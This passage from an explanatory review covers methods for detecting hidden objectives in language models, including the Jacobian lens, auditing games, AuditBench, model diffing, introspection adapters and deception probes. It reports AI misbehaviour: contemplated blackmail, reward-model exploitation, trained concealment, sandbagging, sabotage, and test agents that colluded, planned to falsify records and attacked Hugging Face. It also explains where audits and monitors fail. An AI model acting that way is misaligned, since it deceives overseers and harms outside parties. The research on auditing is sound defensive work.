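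Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Removing the features for the planned word made models worse at this. Where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five often corrected the error, while boosting random features didn't help. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones didn't shape the line to fit it.

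Two other studies found more signs of planning in verse. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can predict the rhyming word at the line break, and that this ability emerges as models get larger. *What's the plan?* (2026) used steering to give models a different rhyme, which changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Hanna and Ameisen consider evidence from probes alone too weak. The steering result is stronger, but it only shows what a model does with a plan it is given and doesn't measure how often it makes its own.

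The planning features Hanna and Ameisen found seem to represent the planned word and aren't specific to planning, which complicates objective detection. The feature for "accountant" would presumably also be active in an article about accountants, so finding it active doesn't show that the model is planning to write the word.

### Reading without a list of goals

Colognese and Jose's method needs a list of possible targets, but a language model can take on almost any goal that a prompt can describe. Researchers at Anthropic went some way towards removing the need for a list in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, scores every token in the model's vocabulary by how far the current activations dispose the model to produce that token, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

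J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model could put into words in many contexts, not just what it will say next.

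These lists often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers before the model answered 8. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

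The same kind of swap worked on a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the list contained "fight", and the next line ended in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. These swaps alter only two directions in the activations, but the researchers apply them at every token and over a range of layers. That may be why they worked, while single-layer patches in GPT-OSS-20B did nothing.

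"Spider" and "fight" are steps in a task. Another experiment came closer to finding a rule for choosing actions. The prompt showed the model's past choices between A and B and said that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. The lens's list contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's next choice. This is good evidence that the lens found the strategy the model was using. But the experiment didn't show why a happy outcome led the model to repeat its choice, which is closer to what an overseer would mean by an objective.

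A model's current thoughts can also be a misleading guide to what it will do. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Just before the model began its response, the list contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". An overseer who took these words for the model's goals would have expected blackmail, but the model attempted it in none of 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its suspicion that the scenario was staged had helped hold it back. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

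The most promising result for detecting objectives comes from a model that was deliberately given the objective of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the prompt was to multiply 17 by 23, and neither word ever appeared for a comparison model. The words therefore seem to reflect a lasting trait rather than a response to the prompt. However, the researchers already knew which two words to count, and the words appeared among ordinary ones like "chat" and "assistant". Someone who didn't know the objective might not have noticed them, and couldn't have told from the list whether the model was trying to exploit biases or avoid them.

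The lens also misses a good deal. It only finds concepts that match a single token, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what determines which concepts enter this part of the activations. Many routine computations bypass it. For example, when the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model called the language French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. This gap is serious because the habits that training has reinforced most often may be the hardest to see. Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, so the basic method does seem to work outside Anthropic's models.

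### One model, many agents

A single language model can write the lines of a detective, a murderer and a customer service assistant, each with a different aim. A tool might correctly find "revenge" in the model's activations when it is a character in a story who wants revenge. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier research which found that the same internal directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant. If the same is true of aims, an overseer would need to know whose aim the tool has found.

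Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to give the assistant character a special place, making its reactions part of how the model reads a user's words. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While the model is still reading this message, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained version, but "pain" and "now" in the version from before post-training.

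The lens also detects some departures from the assistant's usual character. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the lens's output at the start of the model's turns, but not when the prompt identified it as Claude. The same words appeared in the output during long conversations in which the assistant had gradually drifted out of character.

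This could help an overseer notice that a different character is speaking, but it wouldn't reveal what that character is trying to achieve. A detector that works on the default assistant would still need testing on the characters users ask for and those the model drifts into.

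## Tests on language models with planted objectives

To test whether a tool detects objectives in language models, researchers need models whose objectives they already know. In 2022 Colognese proposed testing such tools through auditing games. A blue team claims that its method can detect a network's objective, a red team trains networks to test the claim, and a judge checks that the blue team gets its answers from the method. In the maze version, the red team trains several networks to reach different objects, and the blue team has to identify each network's target. The judge is needed because the blue team could also identify the targets by watching the networks move, which would not test the method.

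Each time the blue team passes, the red team sets a harder test. It might train two chess networks, one to capture the king and the other to capture the queen, because the two aims are correlated. It might also train one network to collect objects indefinitely and another to collect them until a certain time and then move at random. Colognese and Jose's maze demonstration the following year did not meet this standard because it had no gem-seeking mouse.

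Colognese also noticed a circularity in the proposal. The red team has to build a network that it knows has some internal property, but knowing this seems to require the tool being tested. The team could instead infer the property from behaviour, since a network that plays chess well is probably doing some kind of optimization. Building a network that certainly lacks the property is harder. A network that makes random legal moves doesn't need to optimize anything, but it might do so internally anyway.

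The red team in an auditing game can't identify a model's objective just by looking up what it trained for, because the model may have learned a different one. In CoinRun, only moving the coin revealed what the agent was pursuing. The red team therefore needs behavioural tests to establish the correct answer, and that answer is least reliable when the model's behaviour doesn't reveal its objective.

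### A model that exploits reward models

The best-known auditing game for language models deals with this problem unusually well. It concerns reward models, which are AI systems trained to imitate human judgement. They score a chatbot's responses during training, and the chatbot learns to give responses that score highly. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

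The model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. This is much better evidence than the training data alone, but it isn't quite conclusive, because a model that had only learned to act out what it reads about language models might behave in much the same way.

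At first the model's answers readily revealed its objective of getting high scores, so the researchers also trained it not to reveal this. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. Three of the teams also received a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list the other behaviours that shared it.

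The three teams with access to the training data succeeded and the fourth failed. The successful teams all found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model what it knew about reward models. On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes. Others took longer, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort in such games at tens of researcher-hours.

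The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one for errors in reward models. The researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt, without using the model's internals, and found the documents about these errors equally well. Both the prompt and the documents discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the autoencoder may have only matched text with similar meaning, rather than revealed knowledge that the model was hiding.

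In another test, searching the data for text like the model's chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes. But the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is close to what an overseer would want, since it connects an odd action to its reason. However, the researchers already knew the reason when they ran this test.

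Simple prompting also produced clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of a secret scratchpad and let the model continue, it sometimes wrote that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The model also revealed more when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. The researchers had trained the assistant to keep the secret, but that training apparently didn't extend to the user's turns.

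Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one model and four teams, and says the game doesn't establish that interpretability helps audits in practice. Another difficulty is that training data played a large part in the game, and a real model's objective may not come from any document that describes it. The mouse, for example, learned to go to the top-right corner without any document describing that goal.

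### Auditors that can forget the answer

People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with a language model agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers could run this agent repeatedly from the same starting point and measure how much each tool helped.

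A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents often stuck with an early hypothesis. When many agents ran in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the rate could rise this much without any single agent becoming a better investigator. The pooling process still has to recognise a correct finding among several wrong ones, as would an overseer who didn't already know the answer.

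Anthropic tested an agent on a game in which it had to find a model's planted objective, and found that interpretability tools and search over the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on another model. In a separate test, a different agent that looks for concerning behaviour by holding many conversations with a model found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

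### AuditBench

With only one target model, nobody could tell whether a tool worked in general or only on that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

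Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they described the behaviour to the model as its own, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the behaviour.

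Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning, used only examples of good concealment. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised examples in which the model had confessed. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, there were 56 models. In the first release, before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, both rates were about 2% or lower.

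The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an audit counted as successful if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
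|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside a conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's messages, and prefilling makes it continue a response that the auditor has begun. These three black-box techniques helped only when a second language model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent.

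The white-box tools included steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the model into words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest targets, which had document training and the milder concealment, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment, they made almost no difference. On the models with KTO concealment, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

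Training method mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which was trained with both transcripts and KTO. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Using text completion with generated prompts, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest group.

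### Good evidence that agents didn't use

Some tools produced useful evidence when tested without an agent but didn't help the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The simplest cause is that agents underused their tools. In two-thirds of runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often started the response with words the model would probably have written anyway.

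Tools also distracted agents. When the agent had transcripts from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. It found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the transcripts, but found the model that puts animal welfare first in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse still, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

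The third problem was getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone who knew the answer would easily recognise the feature as relevant. Tests of whether a tool's output contains evidence for a known behaviour can therefore overestimate how useful the tool would be in a real audit.

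A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect ready-made prompts to help less as agents improve.

### Why black-box tools came out ahead

The winning techniques seem to have worked largely by getting models to reproduce their training data. Text completion suits a model trained on documents because it returns the model to the format in which it learned about the behaviour. User sampling worked on the model that praises Anthropic researchers because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such a user and saw the model respond differently. With the milder concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, and no white-box tool helped.

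This resembles the earlier game, in which the breakthrough came from finding the training documents. It is a sensible way to audit a fine-tuned model, but it provides less evidence about whether the tools can find an objective that the training data doesn't describe or demonstrate.

The comparison with white-box tools is also uneven, because the autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle returned readings only from 50 fixed prompts, while the successful black-box tools generated new prompts from the agent's hints. A model that favours Russia in policy discussions may show nothing unusual internally until a policy discussion begins. Letting the agent choose the prompts for the white-box tools would make the test fairer, although it would still need some idea of which prompts to try.

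In one case, the fixed prompts were enough for the autoencoder to help. On a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, it showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. With the activation oracle, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools, and this model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

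AuditBench tests the detection of behaviours more than the detection of objectives. An agent can correctly report that a model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues, but not learn what outcome the model is pursuing, if any. A few of the models are closer to having an objective, such as the one that tries to make users emotionally attached to it. Even then, an agent can guess the aim correctly without explaining how the model represents it or uses it to choose its words.

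Models with planted objectives do not always turn out as their makers intended. The original KTO models sometimes followed the assistant's reply with an imaginary one from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in about 11% of the training pairs, then retrained the models and repeated their experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a stricter check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but this does not show whether it would work on models with weaker planted behaviour. When the behaviour is weak, an audit can fail because of the model rather than the tool.

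### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning to find what changed. Jose's experiment on small agents was an early attempt at this. A planted behaviour in a language model is an easier case, because fine-tuning makes one narrow change to a model that has already done most of its learning.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, compares weights. If W₀ is a grid of weights before fine-tuning and W₁ is the same grid afterwards, the difference can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

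W₁ − W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction in the activations, v, by adding another, u, and σ is the pattern's size. The method keeps only the largest pattern. It did substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, which suggests that a single direction accounts for much of the planted behaviour. On transcript-trained models, however, it did little better than the baseline.

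Some of this concentration comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues built the models. They trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters rather than adjusting every weight freely. An adapter limits the change in each grid to at most 64 such patterns, or 128 when the adapters for the behaviour and its concealment are added together. The main training of a large model has no such limit, so an objective that develops there could involve many more patterns.

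Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, needs only a model's scores for possible next tokens. For each token v after a piece of text x, it computes

Δ(v, x) = ℓ₁(v, x) − ℓ₀(v, x)

where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the scores before and after fine-tuning. It then counts which tokens are most often among the largest increases over a thousand ordinary web texts. The idea is that fine-tuning a model on baking makes "cake" slightly more likely everywhere, even in text about something else.

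Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of the reward-seeking model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and many forms of "AI", and related to at least a third of the 52 errors. With Spanish or multilingual text, they included words for colours, which correspond to another error about answers in Spanish. This is impressive for a method that doesn't require an auditor to know what to look for. But "Kotlin" doesn't show whether the supposed reward models give higher or lower scores to something in Kotlin code, or that the model is trying to get high scores from them. An auditor gets a list of topics to investigate but still has to guess the objective.

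Other results suggest that these methods pick up traces of the artificial training data as well as the behaviour. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovers planted facts word for word, including exact names and numbers, and notes that the language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing the same fictional person. In one of Kocher and colleagues' experiments, a group of tokens consisted almost entirely of words in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. An objective that arose from ordinary training would not leave traces of this kind, because there would be no synthetic documents written to plant it.

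### Training models to report what they learned

The thermostat example earlier imagined training a detector on many networks with known settings. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this procedure in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one language model, each with a different known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it describe its own behaviour.

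The adapter worked on models unlike those it was trained on. With its help, an agent identified the planted behaviour in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same experiments. The lead may be smaller, because text completion reaches 58.0% in the current version of AuditBench. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, where each adapter was tested on behaviours it hadn't been trained on, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This is one of the few signs that a detection procedure can improve as models grow, at least within one family.

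Developers would need to repeat the procedure for each new base model, using many trained models as examples. *WaXup* (2026) reports that even with 520 training models, the standard method quickly memorises the individual models. *WaXup* tries to reduce this memorisation by averaging the weights of different trained models to create new examples.

The test on the open copy of the reward-seeking model showed a more basic limit, because even with the adapter the model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. It admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour at a time, so its training included no examples of a single aim behind dozens of behaviours. The aim matters more to an overseer than the individual behaviours, because it predicts what the model will do in situations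 that nobody has listed.

### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted objective is probably too easy to find. It is recent and narrow, and researchers usually add it by fine-tuning an existing model, so an auditor may have a copy from just before the change to compare with the final model. An objective that developed over months of training would have grown along with the model's other abilities, so comparing an earlier version with the finished one would also turn up thousands of unrelated changes.

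Minder and colleagues found clear traces of narrow fine-tuning in models' activations, even on unrelated text. According to Kocher and colleagues, Minder and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistically easy to detect and so make poor tests of auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may share this weakness. The AuditBench results are consistent with the objection. The tools did best on models trained on descriptions of their behaviour and worse on those trained only on demonstrations, and training data rarely describes objectives that arise naturally.

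Shenoy and colleagues tested the effect of a behaviour's age more directly. For each of two AuditBench behaviours, they built an adapter for a base model that already had the behaviour. The adapter got the models to report these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added later. Direct questioning never got the models to report them. But the older behaviours were also planted, so the experiment only compares more recent planted behaviours with less recent ones. It doesn't show how well the adapter would work on behaviours that nobody planted.

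Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours nobody had planted. Their system runs a model on ordinary prompts, picks out odd behaviour, and looks for the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, misleading names for a function's parameters caused Google's Gemma to make a coding error. The researchers then asked another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. The predictor always saw the transcript, and could sometimes also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that translates activations into ordinary language.

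These three tools were chosen because each had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor, despite many attempts to get more out of the tools. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed these. It almost never described one as causing the other.

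This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but other differences could explain the result. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. The task was also different, because in an auditing game the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas here it saw the behaviour and had to predict what affected it. A tool could help with one task but not the other. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of using natural behaviours would require running the same prediction test on planted ones.

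### The case for planted models

So far, researchers can tell how much an audit missed only in language models with planted objectives. They have no list of other models' objectives, so they can't calculate what share a tool found.

Failures on planted models are more informative than successes. If a tool can't find an objective that researchers recently inserted, there is little reason to trust it to find one that has been developing for months. This argument isn't conclusive, since a long-standing objective could be represented more clearly than a planted one, and some test models have been trained to conceal their objectives more than a natural model might be. But it still gives researchers a useful way to reject tools.

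Planted properties can be hard to find. In the sandbagging games of Taylor and colleagues (2025), a red team trained two models to underperform deliberately on certain tests and mixed them with three harmless decoys. Auditors classified only one of the five correctly, according to Kocher and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later did somewhat better than earlier methods on the two underperforming models. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't deliberately underperforming, but it didn't identify what the two models were actually doing.

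Planted models are also useful for checking whether an existing audit catches obvious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A person working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had found and correctly described sabotage by the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts per audit setting, a failure that would have gone unnoticed without planted saboteurs.

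Methods developed on models with planted objectives have sometimes also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic used its auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 before release, and one of them found that two copies of the model in a long conversation often drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. The agent found this by talking to the model, so the result supports automated black-box auditing more than white-box detection of objectives.

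Researchers can also make planted models more realistic by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues added up to twice as much ordinary text as text about the planted topic. The method of Minder and colleagues performed worse as the share of ordinary text rose, and Diff Mining outperformed it at every ratio. A stronger test would let an objective emerge from rewards during a model's main training, as the mouse's preference for the corner did. Researchers would then test the model in new situations to establish what the objective is before giving the model to auditors. This would be slow and expensive with a large language model, and the objective might not be clear enough to check the auditors' answers against.

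## Whether future systems will resemble the ones tested

In auditing games, researchers choose the model's objective, and it stays fixed while auditors look for it. Future systems could differ in ways that more games of the same kind wouldn't reveal. A system might recognise a test and hide its objective, or acquire that objective only after it is in use. It might also represent its objective in concepts that people don't have, so that an overseer who found it still couldn't understand it.

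### Systems that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it represented the situation as a test, both in Anthropic's pre-release audit and in the staged blackmail scenario. In both cases, researchers could find that representation in the model's activations and remove it. White-box tools can therefore partly correct behavioural tests for this effect, provided the model doesn't also evade the tools.

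A system can also be wrong about how people are testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record.

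The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may never have learned to disguise it because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, a method of oversight may stay informative for longer when developers keep it out of training.

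Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers treat interpretability like a test set, the examples they hold back from training so that they can check the result. If developers trained a model directly on what the tools report, the tools would no longer provide an independent check. Consulting the tools too often while developing one model would weaken their independence more slowly, because each change made in response gives the training process a little information about the check.

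A model that already has a reason to hide its objective can mislead interpretability tools even if they were never used in training. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that models told to deceive have misled both white-box and black-box audits.

One reply is that concealing an objective takes work that may leave traces. *Interpretability*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes the question of whether training a model to keep a secret might make white-box methods more effective. AuditBench gives little support for this, since white-box tools slightly worsened the auditor's performance on the models trained most strongly to conceal. Colognese proposed detecting the objective to deceive before the system can hide it, which would require checks throughout training.

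### Lie detectors on unfamiliar ground

Deception probes are the closest comparison for an objective detector used in unfamiliar conditions. They are meant to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is a lie. Experimenters can get a model to lie on many topics and label the results, but it is much harder to produce and label examples of different objectives.

A good lie detector would also help to find objectives, because an overseer could ask a system about its aims and check whether the answer was honest. AISI suggests interrogating a system while monitoring its activations. The overseer could then test a particular claim, and the activations might reveal a lie even if the answer were convincing.

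Researchers have not settled how far such probes transfer. AISI's list of problems includes whether lie detection scales well from weaker to more capable models, and how to argue that a technique developed on current models will work on future ones. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, says that generalisation to unfamiliar data is under-explored and that answering the question will take much larger and more diverse datasets. FAR.AI is arguing for white-box tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

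White-box detectors may generalise worse than black-box ones because they start with less knowledge. A language model that reads transcripts for signs of deception already has broad knowledge of the world, whereas a linear probe starts from random numbers and learns only from its training examples. The probe can extract only what the model being tested stores linearly, and it may pick out the wrong representation.

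This last failure resembles the agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors, except that now the detector has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a model's activations represent two facts about a statement. Let f be 1 if the model thinks the statement is false and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the model intends to deceive and 0 otherwise. A simple probe might compute

score = αf + βd

Suppose a lie-detecting probe outputs αf + βd, where f is 1 if a statement is false, d is 1 if it is meant to deceive, and each is otherwise 0. If every lie in the training data is both false and deliberate, and every other statement is both true and sincere, then f always equals d. Training can fix the sum of α and β but not how it divides between them, so a probe with α = 1 and β = 0 and a probe with α = 0 and β = 1 would both be perfect on this data. The first probe would miss a case where the model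 misleads someone with a carefully chosen truth, because f is 0 even though d is 1. It would also raise a false alarm if the model said something false while playing a character, with no intention of deceiving anyone.

AISI lists this as a difficulty. It asks whether researchers can distinguish intent to deceive from truthfulness, and whether a probe that seems to track what the model believes might instead track what the model thinks its user believes. Training examples that have one of these properties without the other would help, just as moving the coin helped in CoinRun, but somebody has to think of the properties first.

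A more ambitious possibility on AISI's list is a universal lying mechanism that a very capable system would have to use to deceive anyone. If it exists, researchers could look for it in each new system, much as Colognese and Jose look for target information, without relying on an old probe. It is not yet known whether there is such a mechanism.

Evidence from related tools is mixed. Google DeepMind's classifiers built on autoencoder features mostly failed to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters were more accurate on larger models, but each adapter works only with its own base model, so this doesn't show that a detector built for one model would work on another without retraining.

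### Objectives that change in use

Colognese gave several reasons why an objective might change after release. A system may need to learn new intermediate goals that depend on where it is deployed. Its developers may want feedback to update its goals, or training may not have fully settled them. With language models, a new prompt can change the model's objective within seconds.

Developers could keep checking a system after its first tests. Neel Nanda distinguishes evaluation, which can be slow and use a lot of compute, from monitoring, which has to use little enough to run all the time. Probes need little compute, so they could serve as a first layer that triggers a more intensive check when something looks wrong. This works best for dangers that developers can name in advance. A probe for one known target won't detect a different target that the system adopts later, so the monitor would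 also have to recognise new objectives.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how quickly differences between tested and future systems can matter. Each agent started with a hacking exercise, and many of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to share work and assign each other tasks. Some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments for the group. One, with a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run early for the others' benefit, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. Another planned a risky experiment but dropped it shortly before submitting its work, because the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit.

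An overseer who checked these agents at the start would probably have found only the aim of passing the exercise. It is less clear that their basic objective changed. Most of what they did for the group could also have helped them pass, and agents that gave up their own chance of passing often thought they would fail anyway. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so the message board may have triggered a disposition they already had. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this. Separating these explanations would require giving similar agents a good chance of passing alone and seeing whether they still made sacrifices for the others.

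### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Investigators of the incident also had to work out a motive that nobody had planted. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing solutions mattered less.

The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning. These are records of text and actions, and the attribution doesn't seem to have used the models' internals. Researchers can normally recompute a model's activations by running it over a saved transcript. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and the investigators couldn't even query it.

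There was far too much text for three people to read in six days on site, so they used AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. These analysts examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged every motive each agent expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
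| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed one of these motives and 89 expressed the other, so at least 86 expressed both. The split depends heavily on the analysts' judgement of which motive was the main one. Wijk and colleagues say that the two were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

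Other evidence points to the scorer. Many agents were confident that their exercise was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. The group had also worked out how to produce the answers the exercises asked for, but it kept looking for ways round the scorer because it believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

That belief was false, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents did too, might have concluded from their behaviour alone that they weren't trying to pass. Their written reasoning showed that they were trying to pass a stricter test that didn't exist.

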